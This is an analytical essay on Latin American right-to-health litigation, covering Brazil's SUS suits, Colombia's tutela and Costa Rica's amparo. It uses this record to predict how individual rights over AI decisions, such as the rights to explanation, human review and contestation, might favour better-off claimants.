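# What right-to-health litigation predicts about enforcing individual rights against AI systems

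## Health rights in Latin American courts and individual rights over AI decisions

In right-to-health litigation, a claimant asks a court to order medicine, treatment or another health benefit on the basis of a right to health. Since the 1990s, people in Latin America, especially in Brazil and Colombia, have filed very large numbers of these suits, nearly always individually, and have usually won. Researchers have used court files and health budgets to study who sued, what the orders cost and whether broader court orders worked better.

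Lawmakers, mostly in Europe so far, have also created individual entitlements concerning decisions that organisations make with AI systems, such as whether to grant a loan. They include rights to an explanation, to human review and to a correction. An individual entitlement is a right that one person can enforce alone, whatever happens to others in the same position. Latin American health ministries have faced mass enforcement of such rights for about thirty years. Banks, employers and welfare offices that use AI have no comparable experience, but the Latin American record is some guide to what they and the people they decide about should expect.

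### Brazil

Brazil adopted its present constitution in 1988, after two decades of military rule. Article 196 begins, "Health is a right of all and a duty of the state". The legal scholar Ferraz (2009), in *The right to health in the courts of Brazil*, traces the clause to the "sanitary movement", a group of health professionals and academics who had campaigned since the mid-1970s for health care that reached everybody. They do not seem to have had lawsuits in mind. In a later book, *Health as a Human Right*, Ferraz could find no lawyer or judge among the movement's members. Article 196 also requires the state to guarantee the right "by means of social and economic policies" that aim at universal and egalitarian access, which on its face is an instruction to governments and legislatures.

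The largest of those policies is the SUS, Brazil's tax-funded public health system, which is open to everyone and free at the point of use. It dates from 1990, according to the review *Strategies Implemented by Public Institutions to Approach the Judicialization of Health Care*. Before then, Brazilians had only job-based insurance, private doctors, and a limited network of public and charitable hospitals.

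The SUS does not supply every medicine on sale. It works from official lists, called formularies: a national one, Rename, and others kept by states and municipalities. A commission, Conitec, assesses treatments and advises which ones the SUS should supply. Medicines on the lists are on-formulary, all others are off-formulary, and Brazilians sue for both. *Judicialization and right to health in Brazil* (Vieira, 2023) distinguishes patients' suits for listed medicines that the SUS failed to deliver from suits for products it never agreed to supply. Ataluren, an off-formulary drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, was among the federal health ministry's ten most costly court-ordered medicines in 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2020, although Conitec had not assessed it.

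People with HIV brought the first wave of suits in Brazil. In 1996 Congress passed a law requiring the state to provide free medication to everyone with HIV or AIDS, but new drugs and tests came out faster than the state's programme adopted them, so patients sued for access. That same year judges in São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro and Florianópolis granted the first claimants interim orders. Higher courts upheld the orders, and the issue reached the Supreme Federal Tribunal (STF), the country's highest court. In 1997 the STF had already let stand an order funding treatment in the United States for a patient with Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

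Most later judges relied on a 2000 ruling, RE 271.286, in which Justice Celso de Mello reasoned that the right to health is inseparable from the right to life and follows from it. The constitutional clause on health is what Brazilian lawyers call a "programmatic norm", one that sets a goal for government, but Mello refused to let it become a "toothless constitutional promise". In his view, when the state cites its budget against a patient, the judge is weighing a life against "a financial and secondary interest of the state" and must rule for the patient. Most Brazilian judges came to see health as an individual entitlement to the most advanced treatment available, whatever the cost.

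Much of the later debate about Brazil concerns that weighing. Vieira argues that money in a health budget is not a secondary interest, because legislators fix the budget a year ahead and the same money has to buy other patients' medicines. Vieira also criticizes officials who say the state lacks money, because what a state can afford depends on all its revenue, and the year's health budget is only the share that politicians chose to set aside. Ferraz objects that no country can give everyone the most advanced treatment for everything, so a right to such treatment can survive only while few people use it.

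Courts could apply the rule easily because a doctor's prescription was enough to prove the unmet health need that a claimant had to show. In the studies Ferraz reviewed, claimants won 82% of cases in the trial and appeal courts and nearly all cases that reached the STF. A minority of judges rejected claims because they read the right as equal access to whatever the state could provide within its means. In the state of Rio de Janeiro, the number of suits grew from one in 1991 to 1,144 in 2002 and 2,245 in 2005. By then claimants were also suing over diabetes, Parkinson's disease, hepatitis C and multiple sclerosis.

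Brazil's lack of binding precedent until late 2006 helped keep the suits individual. A judge could decide each new case freely even if the STF had already decided thousands like it. When a patient won a drug, the next patient with the same illness still had to file again. Such a victory has individual effects, meaning that only the claimant benefits. A ruling that put the drug on the formulary would have had collective effects, because everyone in the same position would have benefited.

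Brazilian law has since become much stricter. In *RE 566471* (2024), the STF ruled that courts should generally refuse claims for medicines outside the formulary, whatever their price. To win an exception, a claimant must meet six conditions, which include proving that no listed medicine could be used instead, that randomised trials and systematic reviews support the drug, and that they cannot pay for it. Judges may no longer rely on the claimant's prescription alone, and when they grant a drug they must notify the health authorities so that the authorities can consider adding it to the formulary. The STF's *Súmula vinculante 61* (2024), a binding precedent, requires other courts to follow these conditions. One of the justices' reasons for the ruling was that orders in favour of individual litigants harm the majority who depend on the SUS, which is close to the argument Ferraz made fifteen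 years earlier. Most research on Brazilian claimants covers the years before these changes, when a prescription was enough.

### Colombia and Costa Rica

Colombia's 1991 constitution created the tutela, a fast lawsuit for protecting constitutional rights, and a Constitutional Court that reviews tutela judgments from the whole country. Anyone can file a tutela, with almost no formalities. A Brazilian claim for medicines, however, is a civil lawsuit that requires a lawyer, according to *Judicialization of access to medicines in four Latin American countries*. Flood and Gross write in *Litigating the Right to Health* that Colombian judges had to infer the right to health from general provisions of the constitution. They also stress how little a tutela costs the claimant.

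In right-to-health cases, Colombians mostly sue their health insurer. Under a 1993 reform, public and private insurers buy care for their members and owe each of them a defined package of benefits, which works roughly like a formulary. Yamin and Parra-Vera (2009), in *How Do Courts Set Health Policy?*, report that members on the subsidised plan had about half the benefits of people in formal jobs. Insurers often failed to deliver even the care included in the packages. Between 1999 and 2005 Colombians filed 328,191 health tutelas, and judges granted about 80% of them. Most of these claimants were already entitled to what they requested. The packages covered 89% of the surgeries, 93% of the treatments and 84% of the procedures they sued for. When a judge ordered care from outside the package, a state fund reimbursed the cost.

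In 2008 the Constitutional Court decided 22 cases in ruling T-760 and added a structural order. Such an order requires a change to a policy or institution, usually under continued supervision, instead of granting relief to one claimant. The court also told the health ministry to count health tutelas every year and to explain why if the number did not fall. The number has not fallen, and Colombians filed 312,570 health tutelas in 2025, about a third of all tutelas that year, compared with 24,843 in 2000, according to the latest count, the Ministerio de Salud y Protección Social's *Informe de tutelas por vulneración del derecho a la salud* (2026).

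Costa Rica's equivalent is the amparo, which goes to the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court, the Sala IV. The country has no explicit constitutional right to health (Norheim and Wilson 2014, *Health Rights Litigation and Access to Medicines*), but the chamber built an expansive one step by step. Wilson (2012), in *Constitutional Rights in the Age of Assertive Superior Courts*, credits changes in institutions and court rules with making written guarantees effective in practice. In the chamber's first ten years the number of amparos rose from under 1,000 to more than 11,000 in 2001, and a growing share of them concerned health. *Revisiting Health Rights Litigation and Access to Medications in Costa Rica* (Rodríguez Loaiza, Morales and colleagues 2018) reports complaints from people in the health sector that the chamber routinely put the right to health above financial considerations.

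Rates of health litigation differ widely among the three countries. The review *Is the judicialization of health care bad for equity?* repeats an older estimate of 3,289 health suits per million people each year in Colombia, 206 in Brazil and 109 in Costa Rica, compared with 0.3 in South Africa. The Colombian ministry's rate for 2025 works out to about 5,490 per million. Ease of filing probably explains part of Colombia's lead, but the insurers' failures also gave people many reasons to sue, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

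### Rights over AI decisions

The European Union has the fullest set of individual rights over AI decisions, most of them in its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). People can make an access request, which obliges an organisation to hand over the data it holds about them, and can have errors corrected. When a machine alone makes a decision with serious effects, they can ask for human review, give their side, and contest the outcome. The right to an explanation is only partly established in law. Scholars derived it from the GDPR article that provides for human review, the EU's Court of Justice backed it in a credit case in 2025, and the newer AI Act adds one for high-risk systems. Anyone who thinks an organisation has broken the data rules can complain to a public authority and can also sue for damages.

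It is less clear how a person would contest a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note that the GDPR barely spells out the right to do so, although the right is central. They also argue that the usual explanation software doesn't give a complainant enough to win. It can show that a model makes errors somewhere among cases similar to the complainant's, but not that it made one in the complainant's own case. Better grounds, in their account, are a false entry in the data, relevant evidence that the system never considered, or a finding that other, equally well-supported models would have decided the other way. Their argument rests on definitions and proofs, not records of real disputes, so it addresses what a good complaint would need but not who manages to make one.

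Such rights can give rise to two kinds of claim against a deployer, the company or public body that uses an AI system, as distinct from the one that built it. In a challenge claim, someone demands that the deployer explain, correct or undo a decision it made with the system, or have a person review it. For example, a bank might reject a woman's loan application because its records include a court judgment against someone else with the same name, and she might ask the bank to fix the record and decide again. In a provision claim, someone demands a good or service, such as when a patient insists that a public hospital read her scans with an AI system it has not bought.

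Every lawsuit for a medicine is a provision claim, while nearly all the rights in the GDPR lead to challenge claims, which makes it harder to apply the Latin American findings to AI decisions. The difference is smaller for some health suits. A Colombian who sues for an operation that the benefit package already covers is asking the insurer to apply its own rules correctly, which is much what a customer asks of her bank when she challenges its decision.

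### The question

If people enforce their rights over AI decisions through individual claims, will deployers direct their care, reviewers and corrections to the people most able to sue?

Health ministries are short of money for medicines, while banks and welfare offices are more likely to be short of staff time to reopen files and work out why a system made a decision. If a faulty system at a welfare office wrongly cuts off a thousand people, fifty of whom have a lawyer, the office could have its reviewers restore those fifty payments and leave the system alone. It could also use the fifty complaints to find and repair the fault, and the other 950 people would then get their money back without having complained. Health litigation has produced both kinds of outcome. Brazilian courts repeatedly ordered the same drugs for individual patients, whereas a 2004 judgment of Colombia's Constitutional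 Court led to the inclusion of an HIV viral load test in the benefit package.

The worry also applies outside court. Freiesleben and colleagues expect complainants and deployers to settle most disputes over automated decisions by negotiation. They assume that the deployer wants to get its decisions right, and they leave open what happens when its interests conflict with the complainant's. The deployer then has an obvious reason to respond first to the people whose lawsuits it fears.

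No country has yet enforced individual rights over AI decisions at scale. Predictions therefore rest on the analogy with health litigation and on some early direct evidence, mainly the records of people who have used their data rights and a handful of group lawsuits over automated systems. The health evidence is also disputed, because studies from São Paulo and from the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul disagree about whether the people who sue are well off or poor.

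## Theory: why claims brought one at a time may favour better-off claimants

There are two main arguments for expecting individual health suits to favour better-off people. Ferraz starts from the health budget and asks how many people an unlimited right could serve. Brinks and Gauri (2014), in *The Law’s Majestic Equality?*, start from a single patient deciding whether a lawsuit is worth the money and trouble. To correct this, Ferraz thinks judges have to narrow the right, whereas Brinks and Gauri think it matters most whether a ruling applies to people who never went to court.

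### An unlimited right and a limited budget

Ferraz is concerned with equity in health, and Brazil's health gaps are wide. In 2005 the infant mortality rate was 56.4 per 1,000 births among the poorest fifth of people in the Northeast, and 10 or 11 per 1,000 among the richest fifth in the South and Southeast. Ferraz reasons that gaps this large can't come mainly from people's own choices, so a fair health policy should give some priority to the people with the worst health. On this view, litigation helps or harms equity depending on whether it moves care towards them.

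The argument starts from the right to health as Brazilian judges came to read it, with no limit on cost. Such a right can last only while few people use it, so in practice it belongs to a minority. People join that minority by reaching a court, not by being especially ill or poor. Ferraz quotes the political scientist Siri Gloppen, who says this takes awareness of one's rights, some organisation, and access to lawyers, technical experts and money. Better-off Brazilians have more of all of these. Because the state pays for court orders out of limited funds, some of the money probably comes from programmes that serve larger and poorer groups.

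According to Ferraz's figures, the state of São Paulo spent about R$400 million in 2008 on court orders for some 35,000 claimants, or roughly R$11,400 each. If a million residents, about one in forty, had won orders at that average cost, the bill would have been R$11.4 billion, or about US$5.7 billion at the exchange rate Ferraz uses.

If judges picked claimants by lottery, an unlimited right to health care would still serve only a minority, because the budget couldn't cover everyone, but it wouldn't favour the better-off. Ferraz therefore needs evidence about who the claimants are as well as about the budget, and sets a fairly demanding test for litigation to reduce health inequality. Most claimants would have to come from poorer groups, they would have to win the kind of care that reduces inequality, such as primary care, and the money would have to be new or come out of programmes that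 mainly serve richer people. Ferraz thinks litigation in Brazil fails the first condition and probably the other two.

Claimants need not be rich for this to hold, since the very wealthy can simply buy the drug. Ferraz cites earlier work in which Gauri and Brinks found that the direct benefits of social-rights suits went mostly to people "in the middle of the social spectrum".

Ferraz does not think that giving poor people lawyers is the answer. If the right is unlimited, more claimants mean a larger bill, and opening the courts to the poorest would enlarge the problem "beyond manageable proportions". Ferraz sees one possible benefit, since a bill that size would force judges and their supporters to accept that the right can only mean equal access to what the state can afford. But Ferraz thought it unlikely that the poorest would ever get full access to the courts, and looked for a quicker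 way to make the point. Ferraz raises a similar objection to the proposal that only class actions, brought by public lawyers for large groups, should be allowed. On this view, the main problem is what judges think the right contains, and changing who brings the case does not fix that.

How much the bill would grow depends on what the new claimants would ask for. R$11,400 is an average over people who, in Ferraz's account, mostly wanted expensive new drugs. If poorer patients sued for an asthma medicine that the SUS already lists, each order would cost less, and the state would already have agreed to pay for the drug. Claims for listed medicines don't depend on an unlimited right, so the scarcity argument applies mainly to off-formulary claims. Even there, it has weakened somewhat in Brazil since 2024, when the STF set strict conditions for winning an off-formulary drug. Vieira's objection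 that politicians decide the size of the health budget weakens the argument less, because a bigger budget would serve more people but still couldn't give everyone everything.

### What a lawsuit is worth to one person

Brinks and Gauri's argument works even if the right is modest and the budget generous. Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of winning a benefit worth *B*, and that suing costs *C*. The patient will sue only if

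*p* × *B* > *C*.

*C* includes the lawyer's fee, but also the time, the travel, the paperwork and the effort of finding out that one can sue in the first place. Much of this is the same whether the treatment is cheap or expensive, so people sue mostly for expensive treatments. *C* is also lower for someone who already knows a lawyer, lives near a court and can take a day off work. For any given treatment, then, better-off patients are more likely to find a suit worthwhile. (The STF's 2024 conditions probably raise *C*, because they demand much more medical evidence, but they also shut out claimants who could pay for the drug themselves, which pushes the other way.)

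Their example is nevirapine, a drug that lowers the risk that a mother passes HIV to her baby at birth. In South Africa a dose cost about $5. If a lawsuit costs $10,000 and has an 80% chance of success (both numbers are invented for illustration), a woman who sues for her own dose can expect to gain 0.8 × $5 = $4, which leaves her $9,996 worse off on average. *The Judicialization of Health and the Quest for State Accountability* (Biehl, Socal and Amon 2016) describes a Brazilian patient suing for adalimumab, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, at $5,678 a month, or about $68,000 a year. On the same assumptions, suing for a year's supply brings an expected gain of about $54,500, which is $44,500 more than the lawsuit costs.

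Five dollars, the price of the dose, is the right figure for a woman who can buy the drug, because all she gets by winning is her five dollars back. For a woman who has no money, or whose public clinic isn't allowed to give her the drug, winning could mean a baby without HIV, so *B* is enormous and under the formula she would sue. She is stopped because she has to find the $10,000 before she wins, and has to win before the baby is born, and the formula leaves out both constraints. So the calculation probably understates how far costs keep poor people out of court.

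If a ruling would bind the government towards every pregnant woman with HIV, no individual woman has more reason to sue. She still stands to gain $4, and she would get the dose anyway if somebody else paid for the case. But an organisation that cares about all of them can add their gains together. The total reaches $10,000 once the ruling covers 2,500 women, and South Africa had many times that number of pregnant women with HIV every year. The Treatment Action Campaign, an activist group, took the government to court, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to stop confining the drug to a few pilot sites.

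Lowering the cost of going to court does much less for these women. Suppose legal aid and simpler forms cut the cost of a suit from $10,000 to $500. The value above which a treatment is worth suing for would fall from $12,500 to $625, which would bring in many new claimants, including poorer ones. The five-dollar dose would still be far below that threshold. No woman would sue for it unless suing cost less than $4, and women who didn't sue would still get nothing.

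Colombia's tutela comes closer to that limit than anything in Brazil. Colombians use it for ordinary care, as expected from the calculation, but each patient still has to file a claim.

Brinks and Gauri use "reach" to mean how far a decision applies beyond the people who sued. Toni Williams, reviewing an earlier version of their paper for Jotwell in 2012, explains that reach depends partly on procedure, such as whether courts follow precedent, and partly on whether other people can get the benefit without facing the same obstacles as the litigants. It also depends on the subject of the case. When a court in Delhi orders cleaner fuel, everyone who breathes the city's air benefits, and poor people may gain most because they have the fewest ways to protect themselves. A ruling that makes it easier to sue doctors for malpractice in India does little for poor people, because such suits mostly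 concern private medicine, which they may not use. The reach of provision claims is harder to predict, because many such claims together can push a government into supplying everyone.

This explains why Brinks and Gauri object to judging litigation by who files it. The direct effects on litigants are the easiest to measure, but the earlier version described them as "most likely regressive and least important in the overall public policy context". Their country estimates include the indirect effects. These estimates are strongly pro-poor for India and South Africa and slightly negative for Brazil and Indonesia.

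Ferraz's budget still matters for broad rulings, because a ruling costs the price of the treatment times the number of people it covers. Nevirapine at five dollars a dose would cost $12,500 for 2,500 patients, while a year of adalimumab for the same number would cost about $170 million. Brinks and Gauri's argument for broad rulings is therefore strongest for things that are cheap per person and that many people lack, which are also the things hardly anyone would sue for alone. A court that ordered the most expensive drugs for everybody would produce the bill Ferraz warns about faster than individual suits would.

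### Defendants who have been to court before

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974), an essay on American courts, divides the people and organisations that use courts into "one-shotters" and "repeat players". A one-shotter, such as someone injured in a car accident, rarely goes to court and has a lot at stake. A repeat player, such as an insurance company, has many similar cases, risks little in each one, and can plan for the long run. Galanter meant these as the ends of a scale. A health ministry sued by patients is a repeat player, and so is a bank that uses one AI system to decide thousands of loan applications.

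Galanter lists nine advantages of repeat players. For example, they write the standard contract, keep the records that will matter in a later dispute, have specialists at hand, and get to know the court's staff. They can also take risks on single cases because luck evens out over a hundred cases, whereas a one-shotter with everything at stake has to avoid risk.

The repeat players' advantage most relevant to health suits is that they can litigate to shape the rule as well as to win the case. An insurer that expects to lose a case, and expects the judgment to help other claimants, can offer that claimant a good settlement. The claimant will normally take it, having no use for a precedent. The insurer saves its effort for cases that it thinks it will win. After some years the decided cases favour the insurer, although it may have paid generously to settle many others. Galanter gives the example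 of American car manufacturers in disputes with their dealers, which could put $40,000 of lawyers' time into a case they could have settled for $10,000, because they wanted guidelines for the future. For a one-shotter, a lawsuit meant to change the rule is an "unthinkable undertaking".

Brazil's experience appears to contradict this theory. The patients were one-shotters and the state was an experienced defendant with its own lawyers, yet the patients won at least four times out of five. The theory fits the effect on legal rules better than it fits the outcomes of cases, since the victories mostly applied only to the individual claimants. But that was largely because precedent was not binding, not because Brazilian governments settled cases strategically.

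Later research mostly supports Galanter. Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, describes a large and stable body of findings in which individuals do badly against organisations. Epp also notes exceptions, mainly in national high courts, where judges have more freedom and sometimes set out to help the weaker party. Brazil's judges did this too, but in the lower courts as well. However, studies usually have to compare individuals with organisations, which doesn't separate the effect of experience in court from the effects of size, money or stronger cases. *A Classic at 25*, a comment also written for the 25th anniversary of Galanter's essay, states more bluntly that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing itself matters to litigation.

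Epp and Galanter both think that one-shotters do better if they organise. Galanter's examples include tenants' unions and the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, which became a repeat player by choosing its cases to change the law on racially restrictive housing covenants. This fits well with Brinks and Gauri's third party. Epp cautions that over the 25 years after Galanter wrote, organisation and better legal services helped some ordinary people against large opponents, but the truly poor still got very little from the law. Organisations under the most legal pressure, as in employment discrimination, increasingly set up internal complaint systems, with mediators drawn almost entirely from management.

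Galanter also gives a reason to doubt that a ruling for everyone will reach everyone. Courts usually leave it to the parties to make sure their decisions are applied. In Detroit, tenants gained new legal defences against eviction, for example when the landlord had broken his own obligations. Tenants raised them in only 3% of cases, although many more probably could have, and landlords still got everything they asked for 97% of the time. If poor patients have to know about a general ruling and insist on it at the pharmacy counter, they still face some of the obstacles they would have faced in suing.

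### Individual suits as pressure on officials

Despite the argument so far, there is a serious case that individual suits can help people other than the person suing, and part of it is in Galanter's essay. He quotes a lawyer from Mobilization for Youth, an anti-poverty programme in New York, on suing the welfare department. The lawyer said that the legal principle stayed the same if the department bought off one client, but that if it had to buy off a thousand, "that law has been effectively changed", whatever the text said, because the department would change how it treated everyone. According to Williams, something like this apparently happened in some Brazilian states after thousands of patients had sued for particular medicines.

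Biehl and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, from a sample of 1,262 suits for medicines filed in Rio Grande do Sul in 2008. They argue that the suits may be a "grassroots instrument" with which poor people hold the state to account. Many suits for the same missing medicine show officials where the system is failing, which Biehl and colleagues call "practice-based evidence". A series of individual rulings can also have collective effects by leading the state to supply more medicines. Of the 329 off-formulary medicines that patients in the sample sued for, the public system had added 59 by 2014.

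The figure of 59 shows that this is possible but not how often suits were the cause. Biehl and colleagues had no comparison group of similar medicines that nobody sued for, and a useful new drug may both attract lawsuits and win a formulary committee's approval. Among the 20 off-formulary medicines that patients requested most often, the system added seven, or 35%, compared with about 17% of the rest. This difference would fit with officials yielding to the number of requests, but also with these simply being the medicines that the most patients needed.

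Ferraz replied in a letter, *Moving the Debate Forward in Right to Health Litigation*, and questioned whether a suit for an on-formulary medicine reveals a failure. Some claimants want a particular brand when the SUS already offers the generic. In São Paulo, 1,725 suits in 2014 were for brands or forms of aspirin that the public system did not supply, although it did supply aspirin. Other claimants have private insurance and use the public system only for an expensive drug that their policy excludes. Ferraz also pointed out that the "Brazilian model" described in 2009 was defined by the kind of claim and deliberately left out the claimants' wealth. The model covers individual suits for curative treatment, nearly always successful, under a right without limits. So even if poor people do sue in Rio Grande do Sul, Ferraz would still want the model changed.

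That is a fair defence of the scarcity argument, but it concedes part of it. If the claimants are not better off, Ferraz can still argue that the system picks its beneficiaries badly, since the patients who sue are not necessarily those in greatest need. But it is harder to argue that the system makes inequality worse, because a poor patient who sues for an overdue asthma medicine takes very little from anyone else.

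The Biehl argument depends on how officials react. A ministry that receives 500 suits for the same missing drug can comply with each order or fix the problem for everyone, the same choice the welfare office with the faulty system has. If it becomes efficient at complying, the pressure for a general fix might even fall, because the patients with the most energy to complain would already have the drug.

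### Predictions

Court files, budgets and formularies can test most of this. If the arguments above are right, researchers should find the following.

1. Where patients have to sue one at a time and a suit costs them a lot, the claimants will be better off, on average, than other patients who need the same treatment. Most will come from the middle of the income scale and not the top. Many poor claimants in such a place would count against both Ferraz and Brinks and Gauri, unless free lawyers had lowered the cost.
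2. People will sue mainly for treatments that cost a lot per patient. Suits for cheap ones will be common only where suing costs almost nothing.
3. Free lawyers and simpler procedures will bring in more claims, from poorer people and for cheaper treatments. As the bill grows, judges or legislators will start to narrow the right. This last part is Ferraz's prediction alone.
4. At least some of the money for court orders will come out of programmes with poorer users. If governments mostly raise the health budget to pay for them, Ferraz's case is a good deal weaker.
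5. A ruling that applies to everyone will do more for poor people than individual orders that cost the same. The difference will be largest where the treatment is cheap per person and an organisation keeps checking that officials comply.
6. Health authorities will often obey individual orders and leave their policy alone, and will change it only when many people sue for the same thing. Medicines that attract many suits should then join the official lists sooner than comparable medicines that attract few.

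## Court-file studies of who sues and what they ask for

Researchers can use court files to check the first two predictions, that claimants will be better off than other patients and will sue mainly for expensive treatments. A Brazilian file usually shows the claimant's address, lawyer, doctor, illness and medicines, but rarely their income, so researchers have had to judge wealth from other signs, such as the claimant's neighbourhood or use of a free lawyer. These signs suggest that claimants are middle-class in São Paulo, Brazil's richest and most populous state, and poor in Rio Grande do Sul, in the far south.

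### São Paulo

Ferraz argued in 2009 that litigation was probably widening health gaps, and he relied heavily on three studies from São Paulo. Fabiola Vieira and Paola Zucchi looked up claimants' addresses and found that 63% lived in the parts of the city with the least social exclusion. Ana Chieffi and Rita Barata used an index that sorts the city's neighbourhoods into six groups by social vulnerability, and found that 74% of claimants lived in the three least vulnerable groups.

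Neither percentage means much without the population of those areas, which Ferraz does not give. If half of the city's residents lived in the three least vulnerable groups of areas, those areas would have about one and a half times as many claimants as their share of the population would predict. If 70% of residents lived there, 74% of claimants would be close to proportional. An address is also only a rough guide to a person's wealth, since some poor families live in comfortable districts.

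Fernanda Terrazas avoided both problems by interviewing a random sample of 160 people who had won suits in the state of São Paulo. More than 80% had finished secondary school, compared with 39.2% of the state's population in 2006. Over 70% said they owned their home and their neighbourhood was lower-middle-class or better. About 58% had a household income of more than one minimum wage per person, and nearly 12% had more than five.

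The gap in schooling is far too large to be due to chance, which with 160 interviews would move the figure by only about six points either way. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because Ferraz compares the claimants with the whole population, which may include many children too young to have finished school. Incomes differed less. About four in ten claimants had no more than one minimum wage per person, while the poorest 40% of Brazilians averaged less than half of one. The claimants therefore came mostly from the middle of the income scale, with some near the top and probably few from the bottom, as both Ferraz and Brinks and Gauri expected.

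### Rio Grande do Sul

Biehl, Socal and Amon (2016) sampled lawsuits from the register of the Rio Grande do Sul state health department. Patients filed 8,559 suits for medicines against the state in 2008. The researchers took every sixth case from a random starting point and removed miscoded cases, which left 1,262 to read.

Public defenders, who represent people on low incomes for free, brought 57% of the suits. Another 9% of claimants had help from a federal legal office for young children and vulnerable groups, or from university law clinics, and 32% had private lawyers. About a third of the claimants were retired, 21% were unemployed, and 15% did manual or service work, including farming and domestic work. Fewer than 5% had professional, administrative or technical jobs.

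The medicines also seemed ordinary. The average suit requested 2.75 medicines, mostly for long-term use. Of all the medicines requested, 56% were on the official lists, as were 11 of the 14 requested most often. Common reasons for needing those 14 included asthma, high cholesterol and high blood pressure. Judges immediately granted 93.4% of the suits in full by interim order and refused 3%.

Biehl and colleagues also stress that 92% of the claimants lived outside the state capital, Porto Alegre, which they count against the idea that urban elites drive the suits. That figure mostly reflects where people live. Porto Alegre has about 1.4 million of the state's 11 million people, so about 87% of the population lives outside it. The capital was only modestly underrepresented, with 8% of the claimants and about 13% of the population, and the area outside it includes other cities.

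Brazilian officials and some scholars have also suspected that a few lawyers and doctors bring most suits on behalf of drug companies. In Rio Grande do Sul, 311 private lawyers handled the 407 privately represented suits, and 851 doctors supplied the medical evidence for the whole sample. The busiest lawyer had 23 cases, and the medicines these clients requested most often were two asthma drugs already on the official lists. The sample included only one suit in six, which makes the work look more scattered than it was. A lawyer with six suits that year would appear once on average, and the busiest one probably had about 140. That is still under 2% of the year's total, and there is little sign here of a small group running the litigation. São Paulo may have been different, since Ferraz interviewed a private attorney there who represented hundreds of claimants.

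### Free lawyers as a measure of poverty

Ferraz's main complaint in a letter of reply is that the sample doesn't show that the claimants were poor. Public defenders can take clients who earn up to three times the minimum wage. In 2016 that was R$2,640 a month, while the average income in Rio Grande do Sul was R$1,435. According to Ferraz, defenders also tend to relax the limit when someone needs an expensive drug. The fact that 91% of claimants asked the state to pay their legal fees doesn't prove much either, because a signed declaration is enough and judges rarely question it. The files gave no occupation for 27% of claimants, and retired people, who can be rich or poor, bring that share to 59%.

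These are fair points, but some are less damaging than they sound. An income of R$2,640 would put a single person well above the state average, but it would give a family of four R$660 each. Among the 41% of claimants whose occupations are informative, nearly nine in ten were unemployed or did manual or service work. Some of the unemployed were probably too ill to work and lived on a relative's wages, and the 41% may not be typical of the rest. Still, these figures give little sign of an elite. In *On the Heterogeneity and Politics of the Judicialization of Health in Brazil* (2016), Biehl and colleagues stood by their finding, arguing that it rests on several variables and not just on who the lawyer was. They agreed that more detailed information on claimants' circumstances would have been desirable.

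A private lawyer isn't a reliable sign of wealth either. Socal, Amon and Biehl (2020) explain in *Right-to-Medicines Litigation and Universal Health Coverage* that a poor claimant in Rio Grande do Sul can hire one and ask the judge to make the state pay the fees. If this happens often, counting private lawyers overstates how many claimants are well off, just as counting public defenders may overstate how many are poor.

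Ferraz also cites Daniel Wang's finding that people who used public lawyers in the state of São Paulo in 2008 and early 2009 had a median household income just under one minimum wage. Ferraz infers that more than half of them earned above that level and so were not among the poorest 40% of Brazilians. But if the median was under the minimum wage, at least half of them were below it. His conclusion might still be roughly right if Wang measured income per person. If the figure is for whole households, most of these families were poor, and Wang's study is evidence against Ferraz.

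Better evidence comes from the state of Paraná. In *Judicial demand of medications through the Federal Justice*, Nisihara, Possebom and colleagues (2017) studied 347 suits for medicines filed in the state's federal courts in 2014, whose files recorded family income. Public defenders brought almost 90% of the suits. The median declared family income was R$1,200 a month, about 1.7 times the minimum wage of R$724, and only five claimants declared more than R$5,000. People who want a free lawyer have a reason to understate their income, but even if the true median were 50% higher, it would be about 2.5 minimum wages for a whole family, still within the defenders' limit. In Paraná, at least, having a public defender seems to have been a decent sign of a modest income, though most of these claimants were not destitute.

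### Why the two states differ

The São Paulo studies appeared between 2007 and 2009 and the Rio Grande do Sul sample is from 2008, so timing can't explain much. The difference in legal aid probably explains more. Free legal help was new when researchers studied claimants in São Paulo, which created its Public Defender's Office only in 2006, as Nisihara and colleagues point out. They also cite São Paulo research in which private lawyers had brought about three-quarters of the suits.

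Socal and colleagues tested the effect of legal aid within Rio Grande do Sul by sorting the 2008 suits by the claimant's municipality. Of the state's 496 municipalities, 153 had a public defender's office and 223 had at least one suit. Their percentages imply that about 86% of the municipalities with an office had a suit, compared with about 27% of those without one.

Places with an office also tend to be larger and more urban, so Socal and colleagues used a statistical model that holds constant a municipality's population, death rate, urban character, income, illiteracy and number of health services. The odds of a suit were still about seven times as high where there was an office (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 15.1). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so seven times the odds is less than seven times the chance. For a town with a 27% chance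 of a suit, it would mean a chance of about 72%. In the raw figures, municipalities with suits were slightly richer and more literate than the others, but neither income nor literacy made a clear difference in the model.

The sevenfold figure has three limits. Because the sample contains one suit in six, a town where patients filed four suits that year had nearly an even chance of showing none. The state may also have opened offices in places where people were already inclined to go to court, which data from a single year can't rule out. And because the data are by town, they don't show whether the richer or the poorer residents of a town were suing. Still, together with the claimants' occupations and the incomes in Paraná, the figure is reasonable evidence that free lawyers brought in people who would otherwise not have sued, which is part of the third prediction.

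Legal aid can't account for all of the variation between states. Oliveira, Lorena Sobrinho and colleagues (2022), in *Profile of judicialization in access to antineoplastic drugs and their costs*, analysed 2,947 suits filed from 2016 to 2018 in Pernambuco, in the much poorer Northeast. They found that 50% of prescriptions came from the SUS, 27% from charitable hospitals and 23% from private medicine. In the studies they cite from other states, the SUS share was 48% in São Paulo, and the combined share from the SUS and charitable hospitals was 76% in Ceará and 85% in the Federal District. In Minas Gerais, over 70% came from private medicine. They conclude that researchers still don't agree on who sues.

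Prescriptions are a weak measure too. Ferraz notes that a patient with a private doctor can visit a public one just to get a prescription, as happened when some São Paulo judges briefly required public prescriptions. In the Pernambuco files, the median cost of a suit was about $2,480 with an SUS prescription and about $990 with a private one, which contradicts the usual picture of private patients suing for the most expensive drugs. Cancer cases may explain the difference, since cancer drugs made up 41% of the requests and cost far more than the rest.

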